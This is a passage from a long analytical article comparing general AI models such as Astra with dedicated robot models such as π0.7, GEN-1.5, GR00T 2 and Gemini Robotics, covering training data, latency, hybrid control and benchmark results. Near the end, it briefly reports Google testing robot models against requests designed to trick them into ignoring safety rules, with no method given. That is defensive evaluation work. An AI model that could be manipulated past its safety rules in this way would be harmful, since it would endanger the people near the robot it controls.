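Generalist AI, another company that trains robot models, made the argument about data in a January 2026 essay on what it calls "physical commonsense". Someone taking a book from a tightly packed shelf may nudge it sideways to make room for their fingers, or slide it to the edge before lifting it. If something heavy starts to slip, they may put it down briefly to get a better grip. People do this without thinking, and most would struggle to explain how hard they pushed or how they noticed the slip.

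The essay connects this to two older ideas. In 1966 Michael Polanyi described "tacit knowledge", which people gain by doing things, such as riding a bicycle, and cannot fully put into words. In 1988 Hans Moravec pointed out that the skills evolution developed first in humans, such as handling objects, are the hardest to reproduce in machines.

Generalist accepts that a language model can learn another kind of commonsense from text. Such a model rates "playground" as a likely ending for "the boy went to the", because people often write sentences like that. It can also write plans and code for robots. But text and pictures from the internet rarely record what a person's body was doing, what they changed and what happened as a result. Generalist compares learning from them to studying the driving manual without going out on the road.

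Generalist sees a similar problem in much existing robot data, mostly because of teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot by remote control. The controls lag and give little sense of touch, so operators move slowly and deliberately, and a model that imitates them becomes slow and jerky. Speeding up the recordings doesn't fix this, because real objects still fall at their normal speed. The company instead gives people light handheld grippers, which they have used to knit, peel potatoes and paint miniatures. These recordings include the quick corrections people make by reflex.

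The essay includes short videos of robots as evidence. In one, a robot catches a slipping washer and nudges it twice into a tight foam slot. In another, a robot pushes a Tic Tac box away from the wall of a bin to make room for its fingers. Generalist chose these videos and gives no count of failures, so they don't show how often the robots recover this well.

The argument is mainly about training data and much less about sensors. Like general models, Physical Intelligence's π0.7 has no sense of touch. It receives camera images, joint positions and a prompt. Its advantage is that it has trained on recordings that pair movements with their results.

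Astra came out eight months after the essay and makes a strict version of the argument harder to defend. 徐 describes the TacTalent experiment, in which a team at Tsinghua University gave Astra a few demonstrations and showed it the gripper's touch readings as images. Its average success rate on the UniVTAC benchmark rose from 76.3% with cameras alone to 93.8%, and its success rate at pulling out a key rose from 30% to 90%. When the key jammed, Astra compared the touch images from the two sides of the gripper, identified which direction was blocked and adjusted its movement.

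A general model can interpret contact without special training on touch, but Generalist's argument is stronger for fast or very precise movements. According to 徐, testers broadly agree that Astra succeeds less often when a task needs contact accurate to a millimetre, quick reactions to moving objects, or movements that are hard to describe in words.

### How Physical Intelligence builds π0.7

π0.7 was the newest model named on Physical Intelligence's website in late October 2026. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe it as a VLA with about 5 billion parameters. Its main part, or backbone, has 4 billion and comes from Gemma 3, Google's vision-language model. The remaining 860 million belong to an action expert like π0's.

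The model takes images from up to four cameras: one at the front, one on each wrist and sometimes one at the rear. It can also use up to six earlier frames from each camera, taken a second apart, as a record of what it has just done. It then produces a sequence of 50 actions, as π0 did, but in five passes instead of ten.

The team wanted to add robot skills without damaging what Gemma had already learned, so they let the action expert use the backbone's internal signals but kept its training errors from changing the backbone. The backbone learns about movement separately, by predicting actions written as tokens, much as a language model predicts words.

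Training tries to make the recorded actions as probable as possible:

maximise the average of log P(next 50 actions | recent observations, context)

Physical Intelligence's earlier models used a short instruction, such as "clean up the kitchen", as context. The main new idea in π0.7 is to include much more. For a recording of someone peeling vegetables, the context can name the task and the current step, "pick up the peeler". It can also give the recording's length, a quality score from one to five, and whether the robot made a mistake. It sometimes includes images of how the scene should look a few seconds later, which the team calls subgoal images.

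The labels help because robot recordings vary so much. If some operators fold a shirt neatly and others fold it badly, a model trained without labels learns something in between. With labels, it can learn from both kinds of recording, and at run time the team asks for quality five, high speed and no mistakes.

Ai and colleagues tested this on recordings of people folding T-shirts and shorts. They trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of the recordings and on all of them, each time with and without labels. Models trained with labels kept improving as the dataset grew, even though the average quality of the data fell, while adding worse recordings could make models trained without labels worse.

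For difficult manual tasks, the team can also strengthen the effect of the labels. In each of the five passes, the action expert calculates one correction with the labels and one without them, and then combines them:

final correction = C(with labels) + β × [C(with labels) − C(without labels)]

C is the correction and β is a number between 1.3 and 2.2. The formula pushes the movement further in the direction the labels were already pushing it, for example towards a faster or cleaner fold.

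The labels let Physical Intelligence use data that other developers would throw away. π0.7 trained on good demonstrations from many kinds of robots, but also on failed attempts, recordings of earlier models at work, and episodes in which a person had to step in. The team added web data, such as questions about images, and first-person videos of people doing tasks. So a dedicated model can still rely heavily on general training, through both its backbone and the web data.

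Two other models can help π0.7 at run time. One breaks the task into steps such as "open the fridge door". The other, a 14-billion-parameter image generator, draws the subgoal images and makes new ones when the step changes or after four seconds.

### What π0.7 can do

Physical Intelligence had used reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models for making espresso, building cardboard boxes and folding laundry. According to Ai and colleagues, π0.7 performed about as well as each specialist without extra training for the task. It also built more boxes and folded more of the varied laundry per hour. Its training data included recordings of the specialists themselves, which partly explains these results.

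In another experiment, the team ran π0.7 on a pair of UR5e industrial arms, which are longer and heavier than the arms Physical Intelligence had used to collect its laundry data. The company had no recordings of UR5e arms folding laundry, but with subgoal images, the model folded a shirt in 80% of trials.

Ten of the company's most experienced operators tried the same task by remote control, three times each, and succeeded 80.6% of the time. They averaged 375 hours of practice with various robots but had never folded a shirt with these arms. The comparison is one of the paper's most impressive results, but the operators were at a disadvantage because they had no time to warm up and the arms are hard to control remotely. A person folding the shirt by hand would have done much better.

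π0.7 also follows instructions better than the earlier models. In the training data, robots clearing a table always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. When the researchers asked for the opposite, earlier models struggled and tended to fall back on what they had seen in training, while π0.7 could often do it. In a similar test, the robot had to move food from the microwave to the fridge, although the training data showed only the reverse. Here the subgoal images were critical. The image generator that drew them had learned from large amounts of web data, so general training probably contributed a lot to this result.

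All of these results come from the company's own tests. The company tested instruction-following in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data, which is better than testing in a familiar laboratory.

### Speed, and where the model runs

Chen Boyuan, founder of the Chinese company 逆矩阵科技, argues that robots need their own base model because of timing. According to 徐's account of his remarks, a 100-millisecond delay hardly matters in a chat window but may span three control cycles on a robot.

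A robot that waits a whole second for its next instruction will be too late to catch an object that falls off a table. The object drops ½ × 9.8 × t² metres in t seconds, which is 5 cm in 100 milliseconds and 4.9 metres in one second.

π0.7 takes between 38 and 127 milliseconds to compute a sequence of actions. Most of its robots receive 50 commands a second, so even in the slowest case the robot carries out only about six commands while it waits. The team simulated delays of up to 12 commands during training, and the model learned to produce smooth movements despite them.

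But like π0, π0.7 doesn't use new camera images for every command. On most robots it carries out 15 or 25 actions, which takes 0.3 or 0.5 seconds, before switching to actions based on new images. An object in free fall drops 44 cm in 0.3 seconds. So π0.7 can react when a cloth slides slowly out of its grip, but it will usually be too late to catch a falling cup.

O'Shei also argues that control loops and safety functions should run on the robot, while high-level planning should stay in the cloud. A large model in a remote data centre depends on a network connection, which adds delay and can fail, and he considers this unacceptable in industrial settings.

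This is a good argument for keeping safety functions on the robot, but it doesn't clearly favour today's dedicated models. Ai and colleagues ran π0.7 on an H100, an expensive Nvidia processor for data centres. The image generator used four more and still took 1.25 seconds to produce each set of subgoal images. The service described in Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) runs customers' models in the cloud, so those robots need a reliable connection too.

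The dedicated models are small enough that they could eventually run on a robot's own computer. The older π0 already ran on a consumer graphics card, and a 5-billion-parameter model should fit on a robot much sooner than a frontier model will. For now, their advantage is that they respond quickly, whether or not they run on the robot.

### How other companies build theirs

Generalist doesn't start from a vision-language model. Generalist AI (2026) reports that about 99% of the parameters in GEN-1, its previous model, were new, and argues that a company with enough data does better with full control over its model. According to The Robot Report, GEN-1 was trained on half a million hours of real-world recordings, about 50 times π0's 10,000 hours of robot data. The two figures cover different kinds of recording, so the gap in useful data may be smaller.

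Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes the successor, which came out in August 2026. The model takes in 30 seconds of video, along with language and other sensor data, and outputs 100 actions a second. It had been training for more than eight months on activities that people recorded in homes, warehouses, factories and other places, with no simulated data.

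Nvidia chose a third starting point for GR00T 2, which it introduced on 9 November 2026, four days before the news about OpenAI's robotics team. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) describes the model as a world action model built on Cosmos, Nvidia's family of models for predicting physical scenes. The training data covers robots and humans, and includes 100,000 hours of first-person human video. Nvidia released the model openly.

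Helix 2.5 is Figure's latest model for its humanoids. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports the company's results from 30 homes the robots had not seen before. The robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. Helix 2.5 succeeded in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a version trained without Figure's dataset of human behaviour.

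That comparison is good evidence that recordings of people doing physical tasks are valuable. But the robots still failed in almost half of the trials, so they are far from ready for ordinary homes.

The companies disagree about how much general training a robot model needs. Physical Intelligence builds on a model trained on web text and images, while Generalist thinks it can do without one. If Generalist is right, much of Astra's general training may be of little use for handling objects. A fair test would be to train two models on the same robot data, after training just one of them on web data. The published results come from models with different data, robots and tasks, so they can't settle the disagreement.

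### Data from robots at work

Russ Tedrake, a roboticist at MIT, told Fortune that working robots give their makers another advantage. In O'Shei's paraphrase, these companies gather physical data on factory floors about particular sites that general datasets cannot reproduce. For example, a factory may use unusual packaging or have a machine that jams in its own way, and nobody is likely to have posted hours of video of either online.

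The best evidence for Tedrake's point comes from two customers of Physical Intelligence. Physical Intelligence (2026) published their accounts of using π0.6, the model before π0.7.

Weave Robotics' robots fold customers' clothes in a San Francisco laundromat, and remote staff step in when a robot gets stuck. Physical Intelligence first adapted the π0.6 model to the job with additional training. It then also included Weave's recordings in the model's earlier, broader training. This reduced repeated missed grasps by 42% and halved the number of times staff had to step in per load.

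Ultra's robots pack online orders in warehouses. The work is hard to automate with traditional methods because items, packaging and machines vary so much. Ultra reports that a robot running π0.6 worked a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. If Ultra measures autonomy as a share of time, as Weave does, a person would have been in control for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. When the model makes a mistake, Ultra's remote staff correct it, and the correction becomes training data for the next version.

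Neither company says how many trials it ran, and the 96.4% figure comes from a single shift. Both also wrote their accounts for a supplier's website, so they had little reason to dwell on failures. But the robots were packing real orders and folding real customers' clothes, often for hours at a time, which is a much harder test than painting a bridge or putting a flower in a vase.

The results support Tedrake's view that on-site data is valuable, but they don't show that only robotics companies can collect it. OpenAI could sign similar agreements with warehouses, and it already has a data laboratory. 徐 reports that some people in the industry expect Astra's weaknesses to be temporary because nobody has yet optimised it for physical work. If OpenAI fixed those weaknesses by training its general models on factory data, Tedrake would be right about the data, but there would be less reason to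 build a separate robot model.

Physical Intelligence is trying to turn this kind of customer data into a business. Since October 2026, developers in a trial programme have been able to upload their own recordings, adapt one of the company's models and run it over the internet. The company says it can update the models behind the service quickly, which would give robot owners some of the benefit of a general model. Ultra says each step from π0 to π0.5 and π0.6 brought a clear improvement.

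It isn't yet clear how much customers will pay for dedicated robot models. *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026) reports that in late October Physical Intelligence was negotiating to raise at least $1 billion. So investors were still interested in dedicated models almost two months after Astra came out, even though the company, the best known in the field, had no revenue.

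### Learning new tasks

The main weakness of dedicated models is that they depend on what is in their training data. 徐 writes that older VLAs could fail if someone replaced a green cup with a red one. π0.7 handles much larger changes, but its success rate falls from above 90% on many familiar tasks to 60–80% on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot.

Ai and colleagues also measured how much the variety of the data matters. A model trained without the 20% of their robot data that had the most varied tasks did much worse on unfamiliar tasks than one trained without a random 20%. Collecting more recordings of the same few jobs is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

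Developers have traditionally handled a new task by recording more demonstrations of it. Generalist AI says GEN-1 needed about an hour of robot data for each task on which it exceeded 99% success. An hour is not much for a factory that will repeat the same job for years, but it is a lot for someone who wants a home robot to open one unfamiliar jar.

Physical Intelligence has found one way to teach a robot a new task without recording new movements for it. Its model π0.7 could not cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when just asked to, because the task has many steps and takes up to five minutes. But it could do much of the work when a person gave it step-by-step instructions, such as "open the air fryer". The researchers then used these instructions to train the model that plans the steps, and afterwards the robot did about as well without the person.

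Generalist lets its model, GEN-1.5, learn a task from one example. A person records a demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds and places it in the model's 30-second memory. The model then attempts the task without further training, much as a chatbot can follow a pattern from one example in its prompt. It succeeded 59% of the time across ten tasks, including opening jars and taking money out of a wallet.

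The company raised the success rate to 83% with five minutes of recordings per task, or about 50 demonstrations, and ten small updates to the model. Earlier robot models could need tens of thousands of updates to learn a new task.

Sometimes the model went beyond its examples. The team trained it briefly on recordings of people sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush. When given a banana instead, the robot used it as a brush. When given a dustpan, it scooped up the block and tipped it into the bowl, which nobody had demonstrated. The team also gave the model separate demonstrations of opening a pencil pouch and taking money out of it, and the model combined the two tasks.

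GR00T 2 also learns from very few examples. Docca reports that it succeeded 71% of the time across 50 tasks after one demonstration of each, and 95% after five. Without any demonstrations, it completed 40 of the 50 tasks, though one success in many attempts was enough for a task to count as completed.

These are the companies' own results on tasks that were new to the models:

| Model | Demonstrations of the new task | Success rate |
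|---|---|---|
| π0.7 | None | 60–80% |
| GEN-1.5 | One | 59% |
| GEN-1.5 | About 50, with ten training updates | 83% |
| GR00T 2 | One | 71% |
| GR00T 2 | Five | 95% |

We can't tell from the table which model is best, because each company chose its own tasks. Generalist describes its tasks as simple and short, and says that skills learned from one example break down more easily than skills learned through further training. Opening a jar 59% of the time is an impressive research result, but a product that failed about four times in ten would frustrate its users.

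It is also hard to know how new these tasks were. Ai and colleagues admit that their dataset is so large that it may contain similar movements under other names. Generalist says learning from one example is "closer to reminding the model of something it nearly knows". If that is right, a demonstration mostly helps the model find a skill it already has, and the range of its training data still limits what it can do.

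General models have a similar problem. ASPIRE did much worse on tasks it had not practised, at least with an older Claude model, so a robot owner who chooses a general model may have to spend time on practice runs instead of demonstrations.

### How robot companies have responded to Astra

Many robotics companies have said little in public about Astra, 徐 writes. Some that have commented are clearly worried. Shen Yujun, chief scientist at 蚂蚁灵波, a robotics company linked to Ant Group, said in September that companies building robots on digital world models would find Astra frightening. He compared them to businesses that had specialised in improving other companies' language models, then found much of their work pointless once those models got better.

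His own chief executive, Zhu Xing, was calmer. Zhu called Astra a tool for making research more efficient and said that a robotics company's real protection is its data and knowing how to collect and process it. This is close to Tedrake's argument, though Zhu has an obvious interest in making it.

Others think Astra isn't useful enough yet. Jia Peng, co-founder of 至简动力, said it understands space and unfamiliar surroundings but can't do productive work. He is waiting for robotics to have its "Claude Code moment", a reference to Anthropic's coding agent, and expects that to take three to five years. Chen Boyuan tried using GPT-6 to pick up a cup with a gripper and said it might take 40 minutes to an hour. The industry practitioners Huxiu cites after OpenAI's reorganisation also said GPT could not replace dedicated robot models.

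According to 徐, funding for robot AI companies fell in September, and investors began asking whether a general model could replace the company they were considering backing. Astra is only part of the reason. Funding was already becoming harder to get before Astra because sales had not kept up with valuations.

Nvidia has reason to support both sides, since it sells the processors that general and dedicated models run on. It reported ASPIRE's results with Astra, then released GR00T 2 within weeks. It also gave GR00T 2 an interface that lets an AI agent use the robot's skills in sequence and recover from errors.

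## The case for combining the two

General models and dedicated robot models tend to fail at different things. Astra interprets requests well but is slow and clumsy with physical contact, while a trained policy moves quickly but handles unfamiliar tasks less well. Supporters of hybrid control therefore want a general model to understand the task and correct errors while a trained policy moves the robot.

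徐 says Wang Yunbo, an associate professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, thinks the "slow" part of a robot's brain should be built on a large language model, because VLAs trained only on demonstrations are no longer the best choice for understanding and planning.

### Three ways to share the work

Suppose a robot has to hang a mug on a peg. In the simplest arrangement, the general model only sets subgoals, such as "pick up the blue mug" and then "hang it on the left peg", and a robot policy carries them out. SayCan used an early form of this arrangement. It needs few calls to the general model, but the general model can't stop the policy if it is about to close the gripper beside the mug.

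The general model can also review the policy's actions before the robot carries them out. The policy proposes a short sequence of movements, usually as joint angles. Software converts these into gripper positions, which the general model can compare with the camera images. The general model then accepts the proposal, changes it or replaces it with its own. The robot moves, the cameras take new pictures and the policy makes another proposal. The general model can, for example, shift the gripper two centimetres to the left before it closes, but it has to check every proposal.

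In the third arrangement, the general model positions the arm, then hands over to the policy for the contact phase. The general model carries the mug to the rack and lines up the handle with the peg, and the policy pushes the mug into place. This is meant to start the policy from a position like those in its training data, where it is most likely to succeed. The general model must also recognise when to take control back, for example if the mug slips. Researchers often combine handover with review, so the general model replaces the policy's actions until the arm is in position and accepts them after that.

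### Subgoals compared with review

徐 reports that one team raised a robot's success rate from 5.83% to 25.83% by having Astra review actions instead of only setting subgoals. The figures come from *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (Joint Research Team, 2026), a study by the Chinese AI company SenseTime and several partners. The team used the simulated RoboDojo tasks and a version of π0.5 trained on them. It also counted tokens, the units of text and image data that a model processes and customers pay for.

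| Arrangement | Success rate | Astra tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 6.91% | None |
| Astra sets subgoals for π0.5 | 5.83% | 0.387 |
| Astra alone | 15.56% | 2.560 |
| Astra reviews one action at a time | 23.61% | 7.664 |
| Astra reviews four actions at a time | 25.83% | 2.796 |
| Astra alone, with notes from demonstrations | 29.67% | 9.567 |
| Astra reviews actions, with notes from demonstrations | 54.17% | 19.335 |

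The 5.83% is therefore not the policy's own success rate. π0.5 did slightly better without Astra's subgoals, probably because its main problem was carrying out the movements, which clearer instructions couldn't fix. The "four actions" are consecutive movements, not alternatives for Astra to choose from.

Review almost quadrupled π0.5's success rate. The gain over Astra working alone was smaller, about ten percentage points, but it required only 9% more tokens. Reviewing four actions at a time was much cheaper than reviewing each one separately and didn't reduce the success rate.

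For the last two rows, Astra first studied recordings of successful demonstrations and wrote itself notes and code. Even with this preparation, adding π0.5 raised the success rate by more than 24 points, so the trained policy contributed something that Astra could not get from the notes alone. The best arrangement also used by far the most tokens, about seven times as many as reviewing four actions without notes. Review was costly in an Nvidia test too, at about 11 million tokens and $17.72 per attempt, according to 徐.

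### The Galbot study

The broadest comparison comes from Galbot, a Chinese robotics company. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) reports simulation tests of Astra on tasks ranging from gripping objects to walking. The tests with arms and hands compared direct control by Astra, control by π0.5 alone, and hybrid control.

On RoboDojo, π0.5 proposed 50 actions at a time. Astra could accept up to the first 15 or replace them with between one and five of its own. On RoboCasa365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks for a robot on wheels, it could also rewrite π0.5's instructions. These were the results:

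| Test | Measure | Hybrid | Astra alone | π0.5 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo, 10 tasks | Success rate | 48% | 26% | 15.67% |
| Dexterous hands, 10 tasks | Score out of 100 | 61.6 | 16.6 | 44.2 |
| RoboCasa365, 15 tasks | Success rate | 38.7% | 33.3% | 22.7% |
| RoboLab, 10 tasks | Success rate | 92% | 98% | 36% |

Each arrangement had five attempts at each task, except for π0.5 on RoboDojo, where the team calculated the figure from published results for the same mix of tasks.

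The hybrid did best on RoboDojo, although the choice of tasks favoured it in the comparison with π0.5. Six of the ten tasks came from the group on which π0.5 had done worst, which left a lot of room for improvement. π0.5 still supplied 85.6% of the hybrid's movements. The hybrid scored 100 out of 100 at folding clothes and 64 at building a tower, compared with 40 and 12 for Astra alone. But Astra alone scored 100 to the hybrid's 71 at sorting objects into categories, a task that depends more on recognising objects than on moving them skilfully.

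The hybrid also used fewer tokens on RoboDojo, 624.8 million over 50 attempts compared with 1.132 billion for direct control. Because it succeeded more often, the difference per completed task was proportionally larger, at about 26 million tokens compared with 87 million. This saving isn't guaranteed, though. On RoboCasa365, the typical hybrid attempt needed 108 requests to Astra, while direct control needed 85. Astra spent less time producing movements but still had to check π0.5's proposals.

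Overall, the hybrid completed 29 of 75 attempts on RoboCasa365 and Astra alone completed 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Comparing familiar and unfamiliar tasks is more useful. The hybrid did better on tasks that π0.5 had seen in training, succeeding 40% of the time compared with 22% for Astra alone, but worse on new combinations of skills, where it succeeded 36% of the time compared with 56%.

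RoboLab fits this pattern. π0.5 had no training on RoboLab's tasks, most of which involve picking up and placing objects. Astra could already do almost all of them, and the Galbot Team suggests that the hybrid may have wasted decisions on correcting unsuitable proposals. A trained policy seems to help most when its training included something close to the task. This weakens the case for hybrids in homes, where a robot will often face tasks it wasn't trained for.

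Adding Astra can also make a good policy worse. π0.5 alone set up a mug for coffee in three of five attempts and washed lettuce in two of five. Neither the hybrid nor Astra alone succeeded at either task.

#### Hands and contact

The case for a trained policy is stronger for robot hands with several fingers. When Astra controlled the simulated hands alone, it sometimes pushed an object away as it closed the fingers. π0.5, which had trained on 100 demonstrations of each task, did much better. Adding Astra to π0.5 raised the average score from 44.2 to 61.6, though Astra supplied only 12% of the movements. At storing mahjong tiles, the score rose from 48 to 88. Astra mostly stepped in after missed grasps, dropped objects and failed placements.

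Astra was especially poor at moving an object within the hand. In one test, the hand had to keep turning a cylinder to follow a rotating target. A policy trained by reinforcement learning was on target 76.9% of the time, compared with 0.51% for Astra. Astra usually kept hold of the cylinder but hardly turned it. To turn an object, some fingers must let go and move while the others support it, but Astra tended to keep the same grip.

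The team also tried hybrid control on DexJoCo, a benchmark for two-handed tasks. One hand had to move a disk to a peg, and the other had to place a smaller disk on top. The system succeeded in five of ten trials. This result is weaker evidence than the others because the team let Astra refine its written guidance between pairs of trials, and compared the result with published success rates for trained policies instead of running matched trials.

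In one of these trials, π0.5 was about to release the small disk while it was still above the stack. Astra delayed the release, lowered the disk in small steps until it touched, and returned control to π0.5 to let go and withdraw the hand. Astra therefore made the contact and the policy finished the job, the reverse of the usual plan. In another trial, Astra's corrections moved the disk away from the peg, and π0.5 got it back on course after regaining control. A fixed rule such as "the policy handles all contact" would have hurt in the first trial and helped in the second.

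#### Humanoids

In the humanoid tests, Astra used pretrained whole-body controllers instead of π0.5. Astra set a walking speed and direction, or target positions for the pelvis and wrists. The controllers coordinated the joints and kept the robot balanced.

On the simulated benchmark HumanoidBench, Astra beat the best of three published reinforcement-learning methods on 13 of 30 tasks and tied on one. One of its largest successes was a maze, where it earned 1,359 points and the best of the three methods earned 272. But it reached the benchmark's target on only six tasks. On stairs, it earned more points than any of the three methods, but one of its two runs ended in a fall, and in the other it went backwards.

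The Galbot Team notes that these results reflect the controllers as well as Astra's decisions. The controllers have no comparable results of their own because they need something to give them commands. The team also did not test Astra on these tasks without the controllers. With a different controller, Astra succeeded in 50 of 60 attempts on SIMPLE, another set of humanoid tasks.

In two other tests, set in simulated buildings, Astra decided where to go and the simulator carried out each step and turn. Astra followed written directions in 46 of 50 attempts, or 92%, while the best dedicated navigation models the team tested reached 72%. It found requested objects in 82% of attempts on one set of buildings, though often after long detours.

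Astra failed when it had to describe the movement of a humanoid's whole body. It had to produce 1,625 consistent numbers for each half second of walking, and a trained controller then tried to follow them. Astra never reached the end of one obstacle course in five attempts, while PASSAGE, a system with a trained motion generator, finished it in 13 seconds. This is some of the best evidence for dividing the work, because the same model was better than specialists at choosing a route but could not reliably produce a walk.

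### How Google DeepMind divides the work

Google DeepMind has a leading general model, Gemini 4, and still trains separate versions of Gemini for robots. 未尽研究 reports that the company began the Gemini Robotics series in early 2025, with one model for reasoning and another for action, both building on Gemini's general abilities.

SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026) describes this design, in which an "embodied reasoning" (ER) model plans the task and sends instructions to a VLA, which turns them into low-level commands. The reasoning model also has to judge when something has happened, such as when a cup holds enough coffee. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports 91.3% accuracy on tests of this skill, with an average timing error of 0.96 seconds. Google says the skill helps robots switch between tasks, check their success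 and correct mistakes. That error matters little when a robot is checking that a drawer is shut, but could be too long when a cup is about to overflow.

The newest VLA is Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Google released to its robotics partners on 10 November 2026. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) calls it the company's most capable VLA. Google tested it on more than 200 real tasks, including serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquid with a pipette. Depending on the type of task, success rates were 30–100% higher than the earlier model's in relative terms, and the robots worked 20–30% faster.

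Results on individual tasks varied more. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that the success rate rose from zero to 93% for closing a toolbox lid, from 29% to 75% for taking down a hanging mug, and from zero to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

#### The Mercedes-Benz trial

Google also tried the model in two working Mercedes-Benz factories, in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes the job as "kitting", or collecting parts for the assembly line. Apollo 2, a humanoid made by the US company Apptronik, took metal brackets from bins of loose parts in the order the line needed them and put each one in the matching container. The ER model tracked the overall job, and Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. The robot worked autonomously and had a 96% success rate.

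Google has not disclosed how many attempts the robot made, how long they took or how fast the production line was running. 凤凰网科技 doesn't specify whether a success meant one correctly placed bracket or a complete set. If the robot places each bracket correctly 96% of the time and a set has ten, it will complete only about 66% of sets without a mistake (0.96¹⁰), assuming the errors are independent.

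The robot also needed extra training. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said its performance improved a lot after a few weeks of training and fell only slightly when it moved to the real line (宋, 2026, *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*). A few weeks is reasonable for a factory job that may last for years, but it would be much less practical for a robot that has to do a different chore every hour.

The trial is good evidence that a reasoning model and a VLA can share a real factory job. It is weaker evidence for pairing a VLA with a model like Astra, because both of Google's models were versions of Gemini developed for robots. Google's choice at least shows that a company with a strong general model can still see value in training robot versions of it. But Google started doing so long before Astra came out, so it was not responding to Astra's results.

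### Whether the combination will last

Critics of hybrid control think it is only a step toward one model that does everything. Chong Zhang, a PhD student at ETH Zurich, told Williams that it was "totally possible to have one large model" that is very good at both reasoning and action output.

Recent progress gives this view some support. 未尽研究 writes that until the end of summer 2026, general models were still more useful as a VLA's "co-pilot" than in direct control. Astra changed that within weeks. Xu Huazhe, the Tsinghua roboticist who tested Astra with a split flower stem, explains the change using the example of asking a robot for scrambled eggs and tomatoes. Earlier language models could supply steps such as opening the fridge and taking out the eggs, but a separate robot model had to work out how to do them. Astra can specify movements such as moving the robot's hand two centimetres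 to the right, and the system underneath becomes more like a set of reflexes.

Galbot's results also suggest that adding a trained policy can make performance worse. Astra already did better alone on RoboLab and on new combinations of kitchen tasks. If later general models improve at movement, there may be more tasks where checking a policy's proposals isn't worthwhile.

General models could also replace the robot-specific reasoning model. Google tested its models on hundreds of requests designed to trick a robot into ignoring its safety rules. Gemini 4 Argon, a general model, resisted 99.5% of them, while Gemini Robotics ER 2, which Google developed specially for robots, resisted 82%, according to 凤凰网科技. This is only one safety test, and it doesn't measure how well a model supervises a robot.

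The main objections to a single model are its speed and size, which robot companies also cite. Zeyu Shen, a PhD student at Princeton, told Williams that Astra would not "just take over everything", because it reacts too slowly and is far too large to run on a robot. Better reasoning alone would not solve either problem.

A general-purpose model doesn't have to run at a single speed. A future one could include a small, fast action expert, as π0 does, or its developer could train a small model to imitate its movements and run the small model on the robot. Either approach would still divide the work between slow reasoning and fast movement, but a robot owner might not need to buy a control policy from a separate company.

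The trained policies may also improve. The SenseTime and Galbot studies both used π0.5, and Physical Intelligence has since released π0.6 and π0.7. Astra could accept more of a better policy's proposals unchanged. If the policy could also follow new instructions and recover from its own mistakes, it would need less help from Astra, and a dedicated model, rather than a general one, could replace the hybrid.

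## Which kind does better in the same simulated tests

In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues compared general models with dedicated ones by counting their successes on the same tasks. They used RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark whose public leaderboard already listed 40 dedicated policies. They tested Astra and two other general models and ranked all 43 together. As far as they know, nobody had previously ranked a general model that controlled the robot directly against a benchmark's whole leaderboard.

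Astra came first, succeeding in 22.48% of trials, compared with 19.34% for the best dedicated policy, a VLA called DM0.5. Both figures are low because the tasks are hard, and 27 of the 40 dedicated policies succeeded in fewer than 5% of trials.

### The RoboDojo ranking

Astra made 50 attempts at each of RoboDojo's 42 tasks, with the objects laid out differently each time. It controlled the robot directly and zero-shot, with no demonstrations or trained policy to help it.

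With 2,100 attempts, chance would usually move Astra's average by less than two percentage points, so its three-point lead over DM0.5 is probably not luck. The lead is still small enough for the details of the test to matter.

The other general models almost always failed. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, succeeded 0.88% of the time over the same 2,100 attempts. DeepSeek-Flash succeeded 1.92% of the time, though it had only ten attempts at each task. Thirty of the dedicated policies scored higher than GPT-5.5.

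All three general models used the same path-planning software and the same kind of targets, so the software can't explain why Astra did about 25 times better than GPT-5.5. This gap also means that the September ranking is evidence for one general model but provides little support for the others.

### How much depends on one category

RoboDojo groups its tasks into five categories. These are the success rates in each, along with the best result that any of the 40 dedicated policies achieved:

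| Category | Tasks | Astra | DM0.5 | Best dedicated policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 12 | 30.50% | 10.95% | 17.00% |
| Precision | 8 | 4.00% | 16.75% | 20.42% |
| Long-horizon | 8 | 8.25% | 19.50% | 32.25% |
| Memory | 6 | 38.67% | 47.44% | 47.44% |
| Open | 8 | 31.00% | 2.08% | 4.42% |

The overall figure is the plain average of the five categories:

Astra: (30.50 + 4.00 + 8.25 + 38.67 + 31.00) ÷ 5 = 22.48

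DM0.5: (10.95 + 16.75 + 19.50 + 47.44 + 2.08) ÷ 5 = 19.34

Each category counts equally in the average, so one Memory task affects it twice as much as one Generalization task. DM0.5 beat Astra in three of the five categories, but Astra finished ahead because it did much better in the other two, especially Open, where the robot has to act on an open-ended request or one given in words or pictures.

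Without the Open category, the order reverses:

Astra: (30.50 + 4.00 + 8.25 + 38.67) ÷ 4 = 20.4

DM0.5: (10.95 + 16.75 + 19.50 + 47.44) ÷ 4 = 23.7

This second average comes from redoing Zhang and colleagues' calculation with one category left out. They don't publish it, and it isn't a better measure than theirs. Which model leads depends on what the buyer wants the robot to do. Open matters more than the other categories to someone who wants a robot to follow unusual requests, but a factory that needs the same tube inserted a thousand times a day can ignore it.

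### What Astra could and couldn't do

The differences are even larger for single tasks. On some, Astra succeeded about half the time and almost every dedicated policy failed. On others it was the reverse:

| Task | Astra | Best dedicated policy |
|---|---|---|
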